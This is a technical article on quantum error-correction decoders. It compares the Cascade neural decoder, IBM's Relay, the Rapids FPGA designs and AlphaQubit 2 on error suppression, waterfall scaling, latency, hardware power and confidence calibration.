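Gu and colleagues also report a waterfall on surface codes. In the standard formula, Λ is the threshold divided by p, so matching's Λ of 5.0 at p = 0.2% implies a threshold of 1.0%, about what other studies find. Cascade's Λ of 8.4 would imply 1.7%, and Tesseract's 9.1 would imply 1.8%. The team argues that the decoders' true thresholds differ too little to explain this, so the extra suppression must come from the rarity of the lightest failures. This evidence is less direct because the fit varies the distance at a single physical error rate and doesn't measure how steeply errors fall as p falls.

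The extra steepness disappears when errors occur only on data qubits. In the network-width experiment on a distance-15 surface code, the exponent levelled off near 8, as the standard formula predicts. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. When only data qubits fail, the smallest error that causes a logical failure covers half of a shortest path across the patch, and there are a great many shortest paths. Under circuit-level noise, the smallest such error requires faults that line up in both space and time, and only a tiny share of the possible combinations do.

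Counts from IBM support this explanation. In *Fail fast*, Beverland, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that more than one in 10,000 sets of six data-qubit flips were fatal in a distance-12 toric code, which has the same local layout as the surface code. For a distance-12 surface code under circuit-level noise, their counts imply that about one in 26 billion six-fault sets is fatal.

An older study also fits. Watson and Barrett (2013), in *Logical Error Rate Scaling of the Toric Code*, simulated bit flips with perfect checks and a matching decoder, using ten million shots per setting. At low noise, they calculated the failure rate by counting the lightest fatal errors. A torus of size 11 has 22 shortest loops, and there are 462 ways to choose six of a loop's 11 qubits, so the rate is 10,164p⁶. Closer to the threshold, they fitted a different law:

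$$P_{\text{fail}} = A\,e^{-a\,(p_{th}-p)^{\nu}L}$$

Here L is the size of the torus, and the fit gave a = 32.3, ν = 1.53 and a threshold of 10.3%. For L = 11, the counting formula should work below about 1.7% and the second law above about 3.7%, but neither is reliable in between.

Watson and Barrett found two regimes under data-only noise, but no steep drop. For a torus of size 15, their second law gives an exponent of 7.8 at p = 5% and never more than 8.5, while the lightest failures give 8. The failure rate depends on code size differently in the two regimes, but it falls almost equally steeply with p in both.

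### How new the finding is

Gu and colleagues call the waterfall regime "novel" in their preprint's abstract and write in the main text that it "had not previously been studied in quantum codes". Elsewhere in the paper, they mention "indications of similar behavior" and cite Watson and Barrett and two papers by Kenta Kasai and co-workers. They are more cautious on their project page, where they write that the effect was "noted in the quantum coding theory literature" but "not widely appreciated or clearly characterized in practice".

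In classical LDPC codes, a steep drop in error rate followed by a shallower stretch is textbook material, and the preprint cites work by Tom Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke from 2001 and 2009 for it. Researchers had also seen steep drops in quantum codes. In *Sharp Error-Rate Transitions in Quantum QC-LDPC Codes under Joint BP Decoding*, Komoto and Kasai (2025) simulated large quantum LDPC codes with errors on data qubits and found that the error-rate curves became steeper as the codes grew. They also cite a quantum turbo code from 2009 that they describe as having "scalable waterfall behavior".

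In Komoto and Kasai's simulations, the steep part ended in real error floors. For a code with 4,500 qubits, 98% of the failures in the floor left at most 24 wrong bits. Komoto and Kasai suspect that trapping sets cause these failures. If so, the floor comes from belief propagation, and a better decoder could lower it. The shallow regime in the Cascade preprint is different because part of it comes from the code itself and would remain even with an ideal decoder.

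The closest earlier work is *Fail fast*, which the Cascade preprint doesn't cite. Five months before Cascade, Beverland and colleagues fitted curves with two slopes for the same three bicycle codes under circuit-level noise. They suggested that a large number of heavier failure modes might cause the change in slope.

Gu and colleagues built a decoder accurate enough to show the steep regime at lower error rates than Relay can, and fast enough to measure it there directly. They also concluded that distance alone is a poor guide to how well a code performs.

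### IBM's failure spectrum

Beverland and colleagues start from the failure spectrum f(w), the share of all sets of w faults on which the decoder fails. Unlike N(w), it includes sets that contain a smaller failing set. If a circuit has N possible faults and each occurs with probability q, the chance that a shot fails is

$$P = \sum_{w} f(w)\binom{N}{w}q^w(1-q)^{N-w}$$

The factor after f(w) is the chance that exactly w faults occur. Real faults have unequal probabilities, so the team splits the more likely ones into copies. For example, a measurement error with probability p counts as 15 faults with probability p/15 each. A Gross-code shot then has 255,744 possible faults, of which about 17 occur on average at p = 0.1%.

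Because f(w) doesn't depend on p, one set of simulations can give the logical error rate at every p. For each w, a simulation places exactly w faults at random, many times, and counts how often the decoder fails. But for small w, failures are again too rare to count, so the team needed a formula to extend the curve.

Their simplest model assumes that the decoder fails whenever the faults include one of its lightest failing sets. If these sets have weight w₀ and make up a share f₀ of all sets of that weight, then

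$$f(w) \approx 1-\exp\left[-f_0\left(\frac{w}{w_0}\right)^{w_0}\right]$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope w₀ until it levels off near 1. Many of the real spectra were steeper than this. Beverland and colleagues therefore let the slope change from γ₁ at small w to γ₂ at large w, with the bend near $w_c$ faults:

$$f(w) = a\left[1-\exp\left(-\frac{f_0}{a}\left(\frac{w}{w_0}\right)^{\gamma_1}\left(\frac{1+(w/w_c)^2}{1+(w_0/w_c)^2}\right)^{(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)/2}\right)\right]$$

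The constant a is the failure rate of random guessing, which is almost 1 for twelve logical qubits. The table gives the fits for the bicycle codes when the decoder treats the two types of check separately. BP-LSD is a decoder similar to BP+OSD that needs less computation.

| Code | Decoder | Lightest failing set, w₀ | Slope at small w, γ₁ | Slope at large w, γ₂ | Bend, $w_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
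| 72 data qubits | Relay | 3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 10 |
| Gross code | BP-LSD | 3 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 39 |
| Gross code | Relay | 4 | 4.2 | 12 | 48 |
| 288 data qubits | Relay | 9 (assumed) | 7.2 | 27 | 275 |

With Relay, the two slopes are nearly equal for the smallest code but differ by almost a factor of four for the largest, so the waterfall effect grows with code size. On the Gross code, the slope changes less with the weaker decoder, as expected from the argument about weak decoders.

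Relay therefore has a waterfall too, but its curve flattens sooner as p falls. Putting the fitted numbers for the Gross code into the sum for P gives an exponent of about 10 at p = 0.5% but only about 5 at 0.1%.

The same calculation suggests which version of Relay was used for the factor of 17. At p = 0.1%, it gives Relay a logical error rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per logical qubit per round for one type of flip, close to the 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ implied by the preprint's ratio. IBM's fit is for separate decoding of the two check types, so Gu and colleagues probably compared Cascade with that version of Relay and not with the slower, more accurate joint version.

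### Counting the lightest failures

Beverland and colleagues also counted the ideal decoder's failures with the fewest faults. Counting these failures doesn't require random sampling of shots. An undetectable logical error with ten faults can be split into two halves of five. Both halves trigger the same checks but affect the logical qubits differently, so a decoder that corrects one half must fail on the other. The team found as many of the lightest undetectable logical errors as they could, using the code's symmetries to generate new ones from those they had. They then counted the halves that even an ideal decoder gets wrong.

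For the Gross code and one type of flip, they found 9.5 × 10¹¹ fatal sets of five faults, where each fault has probability p/15. These sets add about 1.3 × 10⁶ p⁵ per shot to the failure-mode sum. At p = 0.1%, this is about 9 × 10⁻¹² per logical qubit per round, less than a tenth of Cascade's error rate. A decoder that uses both types of check, as Cascade does, could avoid some of these failures, which would make their share even smaller.

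At p = 0.1%, the unavoidable lightest failures account for only a small part of Cascade's errors, which is good evidence for the main idea behind the waterfall. The other errors come from heavier modes or from mistakes that a better decoder would avoid.

The Gross code is also unusual by this count. A distance-12 surface code has 3.1 × 10¹⁷ fatal sets of six faults, which contribute about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ p⁶ per shot. At p = 0.1%, this is about 20 times the Gross code's contribution, even though the surface code protects one logical qubit and the Gross code protects twelve. The surface code's lightest failures are rarer than the Gross code's only below about p = 0.005%, where its higher exponent outweighs its larger count.

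Relay was still far from an ideal decoder. It failed on some sets of four faults, and its fitted spectrum implied many more failures from small sets of faults than the count of undetectable errors required. Either the search had missed many undetectable errors, or decoders could be much improved. Beverland and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, and results from Cascade and the telescoping decoder have since supported it.

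The team also compared the larger bicycle codes with surface codes of the same nominal distance. They estimated that with Relay, the bicycle codes would lose their lead in accuracy somewhere between p = 0.1% and 0.01%. With a better decoder, the bicycle codes could instead be several orders of magnitude more accurate in that range.

### Are two power laws the right description?

The failure-mode sum has a separate term for every weight, and weights are whole numbers, so the exponents 10.8 and 6.4 can't each correspond to a single kind of failure. They summarise a curve whose slope changes gradually.

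Results from another decoder suggest where most of that change happens. On the Gross code under the same noise, the logical error rate of Bhardwaj and colleagues' telescoping decoder fell about 190-fold between p = 0.2% and 0.1%. The corresponding exponent is 7.6, with a statistical uncertainty of about ±0.7, which is between Cascade's two exponents and well below 10.8.

If the two Harvard exponents also apply to this decoder, the steep and shallow terms are equal near p = 0.18%. At 0.1%, the steep term would then account for only about 7% of the failures. The physical error rate in the preprint's main result would already be beyond the waterfall, and halving p from there would reduce logical errors about 100-fold rather than 1,800-fold. This estimate relies on two data points and a different decoder, but the two decoders are about equally accurate at p = 0.1%.

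Theory also suggests a gradual change for surface codes. *Ising on the donut* (English, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a simplified case, a toric code with bit flips, keeping only the shots in which no check triggers. The failure rate then follows from the two-dimensional Ising model, a model of magnetism that physicists solved in 1944. At very low p, the lightest failures set the rate, as in the standard formula. On larger codes below the threshold, the rate falls exponentially with distance, at a speed that varies smoothly with p. Separate laws hold near the threshold and above it.

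English and colleagues expect the same regimes in other two-dimensional codes and when no shots are discarded. Their argument doesn't cover the Gross code, for which the Harvard fit and IBM's five-parameter formula both describe the data without a theoretical explanation.

### The danger of extending the steep line

The curve becomes shallower at low p, so a steep line fitted at higher p predicts error rates that are too low. In the invented example, extending the line from p = 0.1% to 0.01% gives 10⁻²⁴, while the true value is 10⁻²¹.

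The extrapolation error would be larger for the Gross code. Cascade reaches a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ at p = 0.1%. If hardware became ten times better, an exponent of 10.8 would predict 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, while an exponent of 6.4 would predict 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is 25,000 times higher. A designer who relied on the exponent of 10.8 would therefore choose too small a code. Even the higher prediction may be too low, because the five-fault sets that IBM counted would alone cause an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a decoder that treats the check types separately.

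Beverland and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Relay. They fitted a smooth formula to directly sampled error rates on the Gross code and compared it with their fit to the failure spectrum. Both fits matched the sampled points, but the fit to direct samples implied that 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ of all four-fault sets are fatal, while the failure spectrum gave 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At very low p, where these sets dominate, the forecast from direct samples is therefore about 12 times too low.

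The alternative is to measure rare failures with a method designed for them. In *Simulation of rare events in quantum error correction*, Bravyi and Vargo (2013) introduced rare-event splitting to quantum error correction, and NVIDIA's team later used it to find four-fault failures in its own decoder. Bravyi and Vargo calculated surface-code error rates up to distance 20 at all physical error rates below the threshold. *Rare Event Simulation of Quantum Error-Correcting Circuits* (2025) extends such calculations to surface codes under circuit-level noise.

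Splitting can also underestimate error rates. Because it changes only one fault at a time, it can get stuck among failures of one kind. Beverland and colleagues showed this on a toric code that is longer in one direction than the other. When they started from an error that wrapped around the long direction, the search stayed too long among heavy failures and missed the more common light ones, so its estimate of the error rate was too low.

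To fix this, they started many searches from failures found by ordinary sampling and passed the last failing set on to the next lower noise level. For the Gross code with Relay, the average of 36 such runs agreed with the fitted spectrum, but the uncertainties were large at low p. Early attempts on the 288-qubit code gave no sensible results. *Fast and accurate rare-event simulation by Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes a faster way to move between failing sets. The method's results matched independent reference values on every code tested, including those where one-fault steps get stuck.

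Nobody has published a splitting run or a failure spectrum for Cascade, so its error rate below the directly sampled range is unknown.

### Later use of the idea

Other researchers have applied the waterfall to leakage, a different kind of noise in which a qubit leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 and disturbs the qubits it interacts with. In *Walking Floquet code circuits for zero-overhead leakage reduction*, Westerheim, Sahay and Puri (2026) compared the surface code with the honeycomb Floquet code, which measures pairs of qubits in a repeating schedule. Their circuits for both codes regularly swap the roles of data and check qubits so that every qubit gets reset.

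They use the same sum over failure modes, citing Gu and colleagues and English and colleagues, but fit a single exponent to each curve. In one of their models, a leaked qubit completely scrambles its partner in a two-qubit gate. The lightest failures they found suggest the same exponent for the surface code and the Floquet code, 3 at distance 12, but the measured exponents were higher, especially for the Floquet code. As a result, one version of the Floquet code fails more often than the surface code at high leakage rates but less often at low ones, an advantage that the lightest failures alone would not predict.

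The effect depends strongly on the type of noise. When a leaked qubit only caused the gate to be skipped, the exponents stayed close to the standard prediction. With scrambling noise, they exceeded it by more at distance 12 than at distance 6, in line with IBM's fits for the bicycle codes. Westerheim and colleagues expect both codes to return to the shallower scaling at leakage rates below those they could simulate, but they think some hardware may never reach rates that low.

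## How fast it runs on a graphics processor and on a dedicated chip

A decoder needs high throughput and low latency. Throughput is the number of rounds it decodes per second, which must at least match the number the quantum computer produces. Latency is the time from receiving the data to returning an answer, and it determines how long the computer waits when its next step depends on that answer. A processor that decodes thousands of shots together can have very high throughput even though each answer takes a long time. Cascade's headline speeds come from such batches.

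### How a backlog builds up

In a memory experiment, a slow decoder only delays the final result. The same is true of a computation that uses only Clifford gates, a limited set of operations that turn bit and phase flips into other bit and phase flips. The control software can record the flips and account for them at the end.

Useful algorithms also need other gates, most often the T gate. To apply a T gate to a logical qubit, the machine makes a logical measurement whose result determines the next operation. The machine must wait until the decoder has worked out whether a flip changed that result. It keeps measuring checks while it waits, so each delay produces more data for the decoder to process before the next T gate.

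Suppose a machine finishes a round every microsecond, the decoder takes 1.1 µs per round, and a T gate comes after every ten rounds. At the first T gate, the decoder needs 11 µs for data that took 10 µs to produce, so the machine waits 1 µs. That wait adds one more round. At the second T gate, the decoder has 11 rounds to process, which takes 12.1 µs, and the machine waits 2.1 µs. In general, the wait at the k-th T gate is

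$$R_k = t\,(f^k - 1)$$

where t is the time between T gates and f is the decoding time per round divided by the duration of a round. In this example, the wait reaches 0.14 seconds at the 100th T gate and 32 minutes at the 200th.

*NISQ+* (Holmes, Jokar and colleagues, 2020) lists a 40-qubit addition circuit with 266 T gates. If these gates came one at a time, ten rounds apart, the circuit would take 2.7 milliseconds with a fast enough decoder and about 130 days with one that is 10% too slow. In the paper's own example, a decoder that takes 800 nanoseconds for each 400-nanosecond round stretches a computation to about 10¹⁹⁶ seconds.

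Several processors can share the work if the decoder divides the stream of rounds into overlapping windows. A sliding-window decoder processes one window, keeps the answer for its earlier rounds, and uses the later rounds only as a buffer, because errors near the end of a window are hard to interpret without the data that follow. Each window has to wait for the previous one, but parallel windows have buffers on both sides, so different processors can decode them at the same time. The review *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (2026) reports that matching lost no noticeable accuracy when the kept part and the buffers were each about d rounds long.

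With enough processors, decoding windows in parallel can prevent a backlog, but some latency remains because the machine still has to wait for the last window to be decoded before a T gate.

### The time budgets

A decoder has about 1 µs per round on a superconducting chip. A round on Google's chip took 1.1 µs. The usual figure for neutral atoms and trapped ions is about 1 ms, but the review gives longer times for recent experiments, with 4.45 ms per round for a neutral-atom surface code and up to 200 ms for trapped ions.

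Latency has a separate budget. According to Jin and colleagues, typical estimates for superconducting machines assume a reaction time of 10 µs, which has to cover reading out the qubits, decoding, and sending the next control signals. Google's real-time decoder kept up with its chip, but its average latency at distance 5 was 63 µs.

In a computation with a billion T gates in sequence, a reaction time of 10 µs adds up to 2.8 hours. At 63 µs, the total is 17.5 hours, and at 500 µs it is almost six days.

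Howe and colleagues point out that the slowest answers matter as much as the average, because one slow answer delays every operation that depends on it. If an operation depends on 100 windows and each has a 1% chance of being slow, the operation is late 63% of the time.

### Cascade on a graphics processor

Gu and colleagues report that Cascade takes about 40 µs per round to decode a single shot on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. It processes the whole shot at once, so the answer for 12 rounds of the Gross code arrives after about half a millisecond. With only one shot to decode, most of that time goes to launching each step on the processor and moving data in and out of memory, rather than to arithmetic.

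Large batches spread this overhead over many shots. Gu and colleagues calculate an amortized time by dividing the total time by the number of shots and rounds in the batch. It is up to 100 times lower than the single-shot time, or about 0.4 µs per round at best. Cascade reaches microsecond speeds only by this measure. If a batch of 1,000 twelve-round shots takes 4.8 ms, the amortized time is 0.4 µs per round, but the first answer still arrives after 4.8 ms.

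The most accurate network seems to take well over a microsecond per round, even in amortized time. Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison of Cascade with their telescoping decoder implies that Cascade takes 10 to 12 µs per round on the Gross code.

Neutral-atom and trapped-ion computers run slowly enough for either decoding speed to suffice. At 40 µs per round, decoding a 19-round shot takes less than a millisecond. Batching also suits these machines, because a computer with a hundred code blocks can measure them all at once, and the graphics processor can decode them together without waiting for later data.

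For a superconducting chip, 40 µs per round is about 40 times too slow. Decoding successive shots or windows in batches helps only when the results aren't needed immediately, as in memory experiments and long stretches of Clifford gates.

Gu and colleagues claim 3,000 to 100,000 times higher throughput, but they compare batches on the H200 with rival programs on a single thread of an ordinary processor, so the gain partly reflects the difference in hardware. A server with 64 cores could run 64 copies of a rival program, which would reduce the gain to about 50 to 1,600 times. The comparison also leaves out Relay on dedicated hardware, which had averaged 0.04 µs per round on the Gross code six months earlier.

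### The April estimates for dedicated chips

In a supplement to the preprint, Gu and colleagues argued that Cascade could run much faster on a dedicated chip. They tested one part of the argument, that the network doesn't need high precision. When they rounded a trained network's numbers to 8 bits without retraining it, its error rates were indistinguishable from the original's. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. A more efficient type of convolution would save another factor of four, for a combined factor of about 60.

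The speed estimates are projections. A distance-19 network of width 256 needs about a billion multiplications per round. Gu and colleagues assumed an AMD chip that performs 133 trillion per second and estimated roughly 10 µs per round. With the less compute-intensive convolution and a width of 128, the same calculation gives about 0.5 µs, which would be fast enough for a superconducting machine.

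This calculation assumes that every multiplier is busy all the time. It also counts each of the chip's 133 trillion operations as both a multiplication and an addition. Chip makers usually count these as two operations, and if AMD does so here, the calculated times double.

The supplement also outlined a chip in which each layer has its own circuit. At a width of 128, the weights and intermediate results would take up less than 2 megabytes, so they would fit in the chip's own memory. This would avoid the data transfers that slow down a graphics processor.

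### How Rapids turns the network into a streaming decoder

Jin, Yelin and Gu developed this idea into Rapids, a family of decoders for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Rapids replaces Cascade's readout with a recurrent one, which lets it decode an endless stream of rounds.

In a surface-code network, each convolutional block updates a site using the previous, current and next rounds. After L blocks, the result for round t depends on rounds t − L to t + L. The distance-19 version of Rapids has 17 blocks, so each result depends on 35 rounds, with 17 on either side as buffers. The network computes each round's result independently, so it already does most of what a parallel-window decoder does.

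For each round, Rapids adds up the final lists of numbers over the qubits in the logical operator. A gated recurrent unit, a network with a memory, then combines this sum with its memory of earlier rounds and updates the prediction of whether the logical qubit has flipped so far. Learned gates set how much of that memory it keeps. The unit has to finish one round before it starts the next, so the team kept it small and placed it after all the convolutions.

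Jin and colleagues trained the distance-19 decoder on 57-round experiments. In tests at p = 0.25%, its error rate per round stayed stable for up to 15,000 rounds. Senior and colleagues tested AlphaQubit 2 for up to about a million rounds, and its accuracy fell slightly at distances 19 and 23. Both tests are short compared with a large computation, which may take more than 10¹⁰ rounds according to *FPGA-tailored algorithms for real-time decoding of quantum LDPC codes* (2025).

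### Why more layers don't slow the stream

Every block in Rapids has its own circuit. While one block processes a round, the block before it works on a later one. The chip therefore finishes rounds as fast as a single block can process them, however many blocks there are.

In the single-chip design for the surface code, the circuit takes in one site per clock cycle. At distance 19, the checks sit on a 20 × 20 grid of 400 sites, 40 of them empty. The chip runs at 424 million cycles per second, so the 400 cycles for a round take 0.94 µs.

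Each additional block increases latency because it needs data from one round ahead. After the last real round, the 17 blocks still need 17 more rounds of data, which the decoder fills with zeros. Feeding these in takes 17 × 0.944 = 16.0 µs, and passing through the circuits takes another 4.3 µs, which brings the latency to 20.4 µs. An eighteenth block would add about 1.1 µs of latency and take up more of the chip, but in principle the decoder would still finish a round every 0.94 µs.

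### How the circuit became small enough

An FPGA has a limited number of multipliers, along with small configurable logic units called lookup tables. Jin and colleagues calculated that the convolutions alone in Cascade's distance-19 network would need about 50 times as many multipliers as their chip, an AMD VP1802, has. They reduced the circuit in three main ways.

- **Depthwise convolutions.** With lists of 64 numbers, an ordinary convolution takes about 111,000 multiplications per site, because it combines every number with every number at all 27 positions. A depthwise convolution combines the first number only with the first numbers at the other positions, the second only with the second numbers, and so on. It takes 27 × 64 = 1,728 multiplications.
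- **Monarch matrices.** Depthwise convolutions never mix the numbers within a list, so another step has to. An ordinary 64 × 64 matrix takes 4,096 multiplications. A Monarch matrix can instead divide the list into, say, eight groups of eight and mix the numbers within each group. It then regroups them so that each new group has one number from each old group, and mixes again. Every input can now affect every output after only 1,024 multiplications. In Rapids, the saving is three- to fivefold.
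- **Small integers.** The convolutions use 8-bit integers, and the weights in the Monarch matrices are 4-bit integers. Multiplying by a small fixed integer doesn't require a multiplier. To multiply x by 5, for example, the circuit shifts its binary digits two places to get 4x and then adds x. These circuits need a fifth of the lookup tables that general multipliers would take.

Rounding weights to 4 bits can reduce accuracy, so the team trained the network with the rounding in place. The weights of the Monarch matrices are built into the circuit's wiring, so if the noise in a machine changed enough to require retraining, an engineer would have to compile a new circuit.

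### Results on the surface code

The table gives the main designs. The power figures assume one round per microsecond.

| Rapids design | FPGAs | Time per round | Latency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, distance 11 | 1 | 0.26 µs | 3.9 µs | 26 W |
| Surface code, distance 15 | 1 | 0.50 µs | 9.2 µs | 82 W |
| Surface code, distance 19 | 1 | 0.94 µs | 20.4 µs | 246 W |
| Surface code, distance 19, fast | 2 | 0.49 µs | 13.0 µs | 216 W |
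| Surface code, distance 19, custom chip (estimate) | – | 0.30 µs | 6.5 µs | 10 W |
| Gross code, width 32 | 1 | 0.30 µs | 6.2 µs | 28 W |
| Gross code, width 128 | 2 | 0.33 µs | 8.0 µs | 111 W |
| Colour code, distance 15 | 1 | 0.67 µs | 14.8 µs | 109 W |
| Colour code, distance 15, fast | 2 | 0.17 µs | 6.3 µs | 110 W |

Jin and colleagues tested the surface-code decoders under SI1000, the noise model based on superconducting chips, at p = 0.15%. At distance 19, Rapids made 240 times fewer logical errors than union-find and nearly 10 times fewer than matching. The suppression factor Λ was 4.4 for Rapids, 3.5 for matching and about 2.5 for union-find. Cascade's Λ of 8.4 comes from a different noise model, so comparing it with Rapids' Λ doesn't show how much accuracy the smaller circuit loses.

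The factor of 240 is large partly because union-find is a relatively inaccurate decoder. Jin and colleagues chose it because, to their knowledge, it was the only decoder previously shown to run in real time at distance 19. They don't report a comparison with correlated matching. In the Cascade preprint's tests, correlated matching gained a factor of about 14 on ordinary matching between distances 7 and 19. Rapids may therefore have little or no accuracy advantage over correlated matching, although nobody seems to have run correlated matching in real time at distance 19.

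Jin and colleagues write that Rapids has the low latency that fault-tolerant algorithms require. But at distance 19, its single-chip latency is 20 µs, twice the 10 µs they say is usually assumed for the whole reaction time. A second chip lets the decoder process two sites per clock cycle, which lowers the latency to 13 µs. Each further chip helps less, because each connection between chips adds about 0.29 µs. The team estimates a minimum of about 8 µs at distance 19, which leaves little time for readout and control. The distance-15 decoder takes only 9.2 µs on one chip.

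### Results on the Gross code

The Gross code needs a different memory layout because each step of its convolution combines data from six neighbours that may be far apart. An FPGA's memory block can return only one item per port in each clock cycle, so storing two neighbours in the same block would cause a delay. Jin and colleagues divide the data among six blocks according to the remainder when the sum of a site's two coordinates, x + y, is divided by 3.

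This works because the terms x³, y and y² in the code's polynomials change the sum of the coordinates by 3, 1 and 2, which leave remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3. The three neighbours of one type therefore sit in three different blocks, and the three of the other type sit in the remaining blocks. The decoder can process one check per clock cycle, so a round takes 144 cycles, or 0.33 µs in the largest design.

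At p = 0.1%, this design is 16 times more accurate than the real-time version of Relay. It is also more accurate than a slower version that decodes both types of check together. The factor of 16 is close to the 17 that Gu and colleagues reported for Cascade, but the two figures use different versions of Relay as the baseline. The real-time version works in short windows and stops at the first solution it finds, so it is probably less accurate than the one in the Cascade preprint. Rapids may therefore be less accurate than Cascade on the Gross code.

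Increasing the decoder's width from 32 to 128 reduces errors a hundredfold. The wider decoder needs more hardware and four times as much power, 111 W compared with 28 W, but the time per round rises only from 0.30 to 0.33 µs.

### Relay on FPGAs

Maurer and colleagues at IBM built the real-time version of Relay and described it in *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs*. Each possible fault and each check in a 12-round window has its own small circuit, and wires between the circuits carry the messages. One iteration of belief propagation takes two clock cycles, or 24 nanoseconds. At p = 0.1%, the decoder needs about 20 iterations on average, so a window takes 480 nanoseconds, or 40 nanoseconds per round. The decoder is as accurate with 4-bit integers as with floating-point numbers.

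The design uses 52% of the lookup tables on one of AMD's largest FPGAs and draws 58 W to decode one type of check. Decoding both types would therefore take two chips and about 116 W, close to the 111 W of the most accurate Rapids design.

Relay's decoding time varies with the syndrome. Jin and colleagues found that the median window needs 6 iterations, but one in a hundred needs at least 157 and one in a thousand at least 383. Each window adds eight new rounds, so on a superconducting machine the decoder has 8 µs per window, enough for 333 iterations. The slowest windows exceed this limit, but the decoder catches up quickly because most windows take well under a microsecond.

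Relay usually gives an answer much sooner than Rapids. Its median window takes 0.14 µs, and 99% of windows take less than 4 µs, while the most accurate Gross-code version of Rapids always takes 8.0 µs. These times exclude most of the delay in moving data to and from the chip. Rapids is more accurate and has no slow windows, but Relay would usually be faster for a machine that can tolerate Relay's higher error rate.

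Jin and colleagues argue that belief propagation is hard to scale up because splitting a single window between chips would require messages to cross the connection in every iteration. At 0.5 µs per round trip, 100 iterations would take at least 50 µs. In Rapids, data cross each connection only from one block to the next, so the delay occurs once per connection.

A more compact circuit can partly avoid this problem. *A Scalable FPGA Architecture for Real-Time Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) describes a belief-propagation decoder for the Gross code that uses both types of check and is small enough for three copies to fit on a single FPGA. Each copy needs about 122,000 lookup tables, compared with 2.1 million for IBM's design. However, in *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code*, Kell, Herr and colleagues (2026) mention a design, possibly this one, that needs nearly thirty copies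 on almost ten FPGAs to handle correlated errors well.

### AlphaQubit 2 and colour codes

The real-time version of AlphaQubit 2 runs on Google's TPUs, which are chips made for machine learning. It keeps up with a superconducting machine on colour codes up to distance 9 and surface codes up to distance 11. Its latency is much longer than that of Rapids, partly because it collects rounds in blocks of 24 or more before processing them. Senior and colleagues put the latency below 500 µs, while Jin and colleagues say it can reach a millisecond. The higher figure may include a small share of slow shots, which Senior and colleagues attribute to the computer's task scheduling.

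On the distance-9 colour code, AlphaQubit 2's real-time version is more accurate than the Rapids design built for an FPGA. Jin and colleagues also trained larger networks without building circuits for them. These networks matched AlphaQubit 2's accuracy with about an eighth of the arithmetic per round, and made half as many errors with the same amount. The team therefore expects that a design using more hardware would match AlphaQubit 2's accuracy.

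At distance 15, Rapids is over 20 times more accurate than Chromobius, a fast matching-based decoder for colour codes. The full AlphaQubit 2 is about 500 times more accurate than Chromobius, but it is too slow for a superconducting quantum computer.

For large codes, it is easier to show that a decoder is fast than that it is both fast and accurate. Senior and colleagues ran their real-time network at distance 23 in 6 µs per round, but the network was too small to reach useful error rates at that distance. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) reports enough throughput for distance 25 on one TPU, but its network was trained only up to distance 7. Rapids' distance-19 result is stronger evidence because the speed and accuracy come from the same trained network.

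### What ran on real chips

Jin and colleagues used AMD's design software to place every component and route every wire in their FPGA layouts. They took the clock speeds from these layouts, the power figures from simulated switching in the circuits, and the delay between chips from a simulation of the connection. They report no tests on a physical FPGA or alongside a quantum processor. Their FPGA designs are public, so their timing claims are easier to check than Cascade's.

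The figures for the custom chip are only estimates. Jin and colleagues laid out a single block in a model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process and multiplied its area and power by the number of blocks. By this estimate, the chip would draw about 10 W and measure 7.4 mm², compared with 1,341 mm² for the silicon in the FPGA.

The IBM team did test Relay on a physical FPGA, but without a quantum processor. Their test equipment sent the FPGA simulated syndromes every microsecond over fast serial links, and they checked its output against a software version of the decoder. *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits* (2024) reports that another FPGA decoder ran with superconducting qubits and took less than a microsecond per round on average.

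Kell and colleagues timed a belief-propagation decoder on a physical FPGA for a different code, which has 174 logical qubits in 512 data qubits. Decoding took 5.1 µs on average at p = 0.01% and at most 97.9 µs, well within the millisecond available for neutral atoms and trapped ions. Sending data to and from the chip over an ordinary network connection added 34 µs, almost seven times the average decoding time. Faster links could cut this delay to hundreds of nanoseconds, but a result based only on a chip layout can leave it out entirely.

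### Power for a whole machine

Useful algorithms need thousands of logical qubits, and on a superconducting machine each surface-code patch would need its own decoder running continuously. At distance 19, the decoders would require thousands of FPGAs and several hundred kilowatts of power, as much as tens of server racks use.

The Gross code reduces the power to about 9 W per logical qubit, because one decoder serves twelve logical qubits. A custom chip would reduce the surface code's power to about 10 W per logical qubit. If a custom chip for the Gross code saved as much as the one for the surface code, Jin and colleagues estimate that the power would fall to about 0.4 W per logical qubit, or less than a kilowatt for a machine with a few thousand logical qubits.

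## Using the decoder's confidence to discard or reroute doubtful results

Cascade outputs the probability of a flip for each logical qubit, so every result comes with an estimate of its reliability. If the probability is 97%, the decoder outputs "flip", with a predicted 3% chance of being wrong. A machine can use this estimate to discard doubtful results or send them to a better decoder.

### What calibration means

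A decoder is calibrated if its predicted chances of error match how often it is wrong. Of the answers with a predicted 1% chance of error, one in a hundred should be wrong. The table shows two invented decoders that give the same predictions for a million shots.

| Predicted chance of error | Shots | Failures, calibrated decoder | Failures, overconfident decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
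| 1% | 90,000 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 0.01% | 900,000 | 90 | 900 |

Discarding the 100,000 most doubtful shots lowers the calibrated decoder's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.01%. It also lowers the overconfident decoder's rate, from 0.56% to 0.1%, because the doubtful shots are still the ones more likely to fail. Discarding only requires the decoder to rank shots correctly. Calibration also lets an engineer predict the error rate at a given cutoff. With the overconfident decoder, that prediction would be ten times too low.

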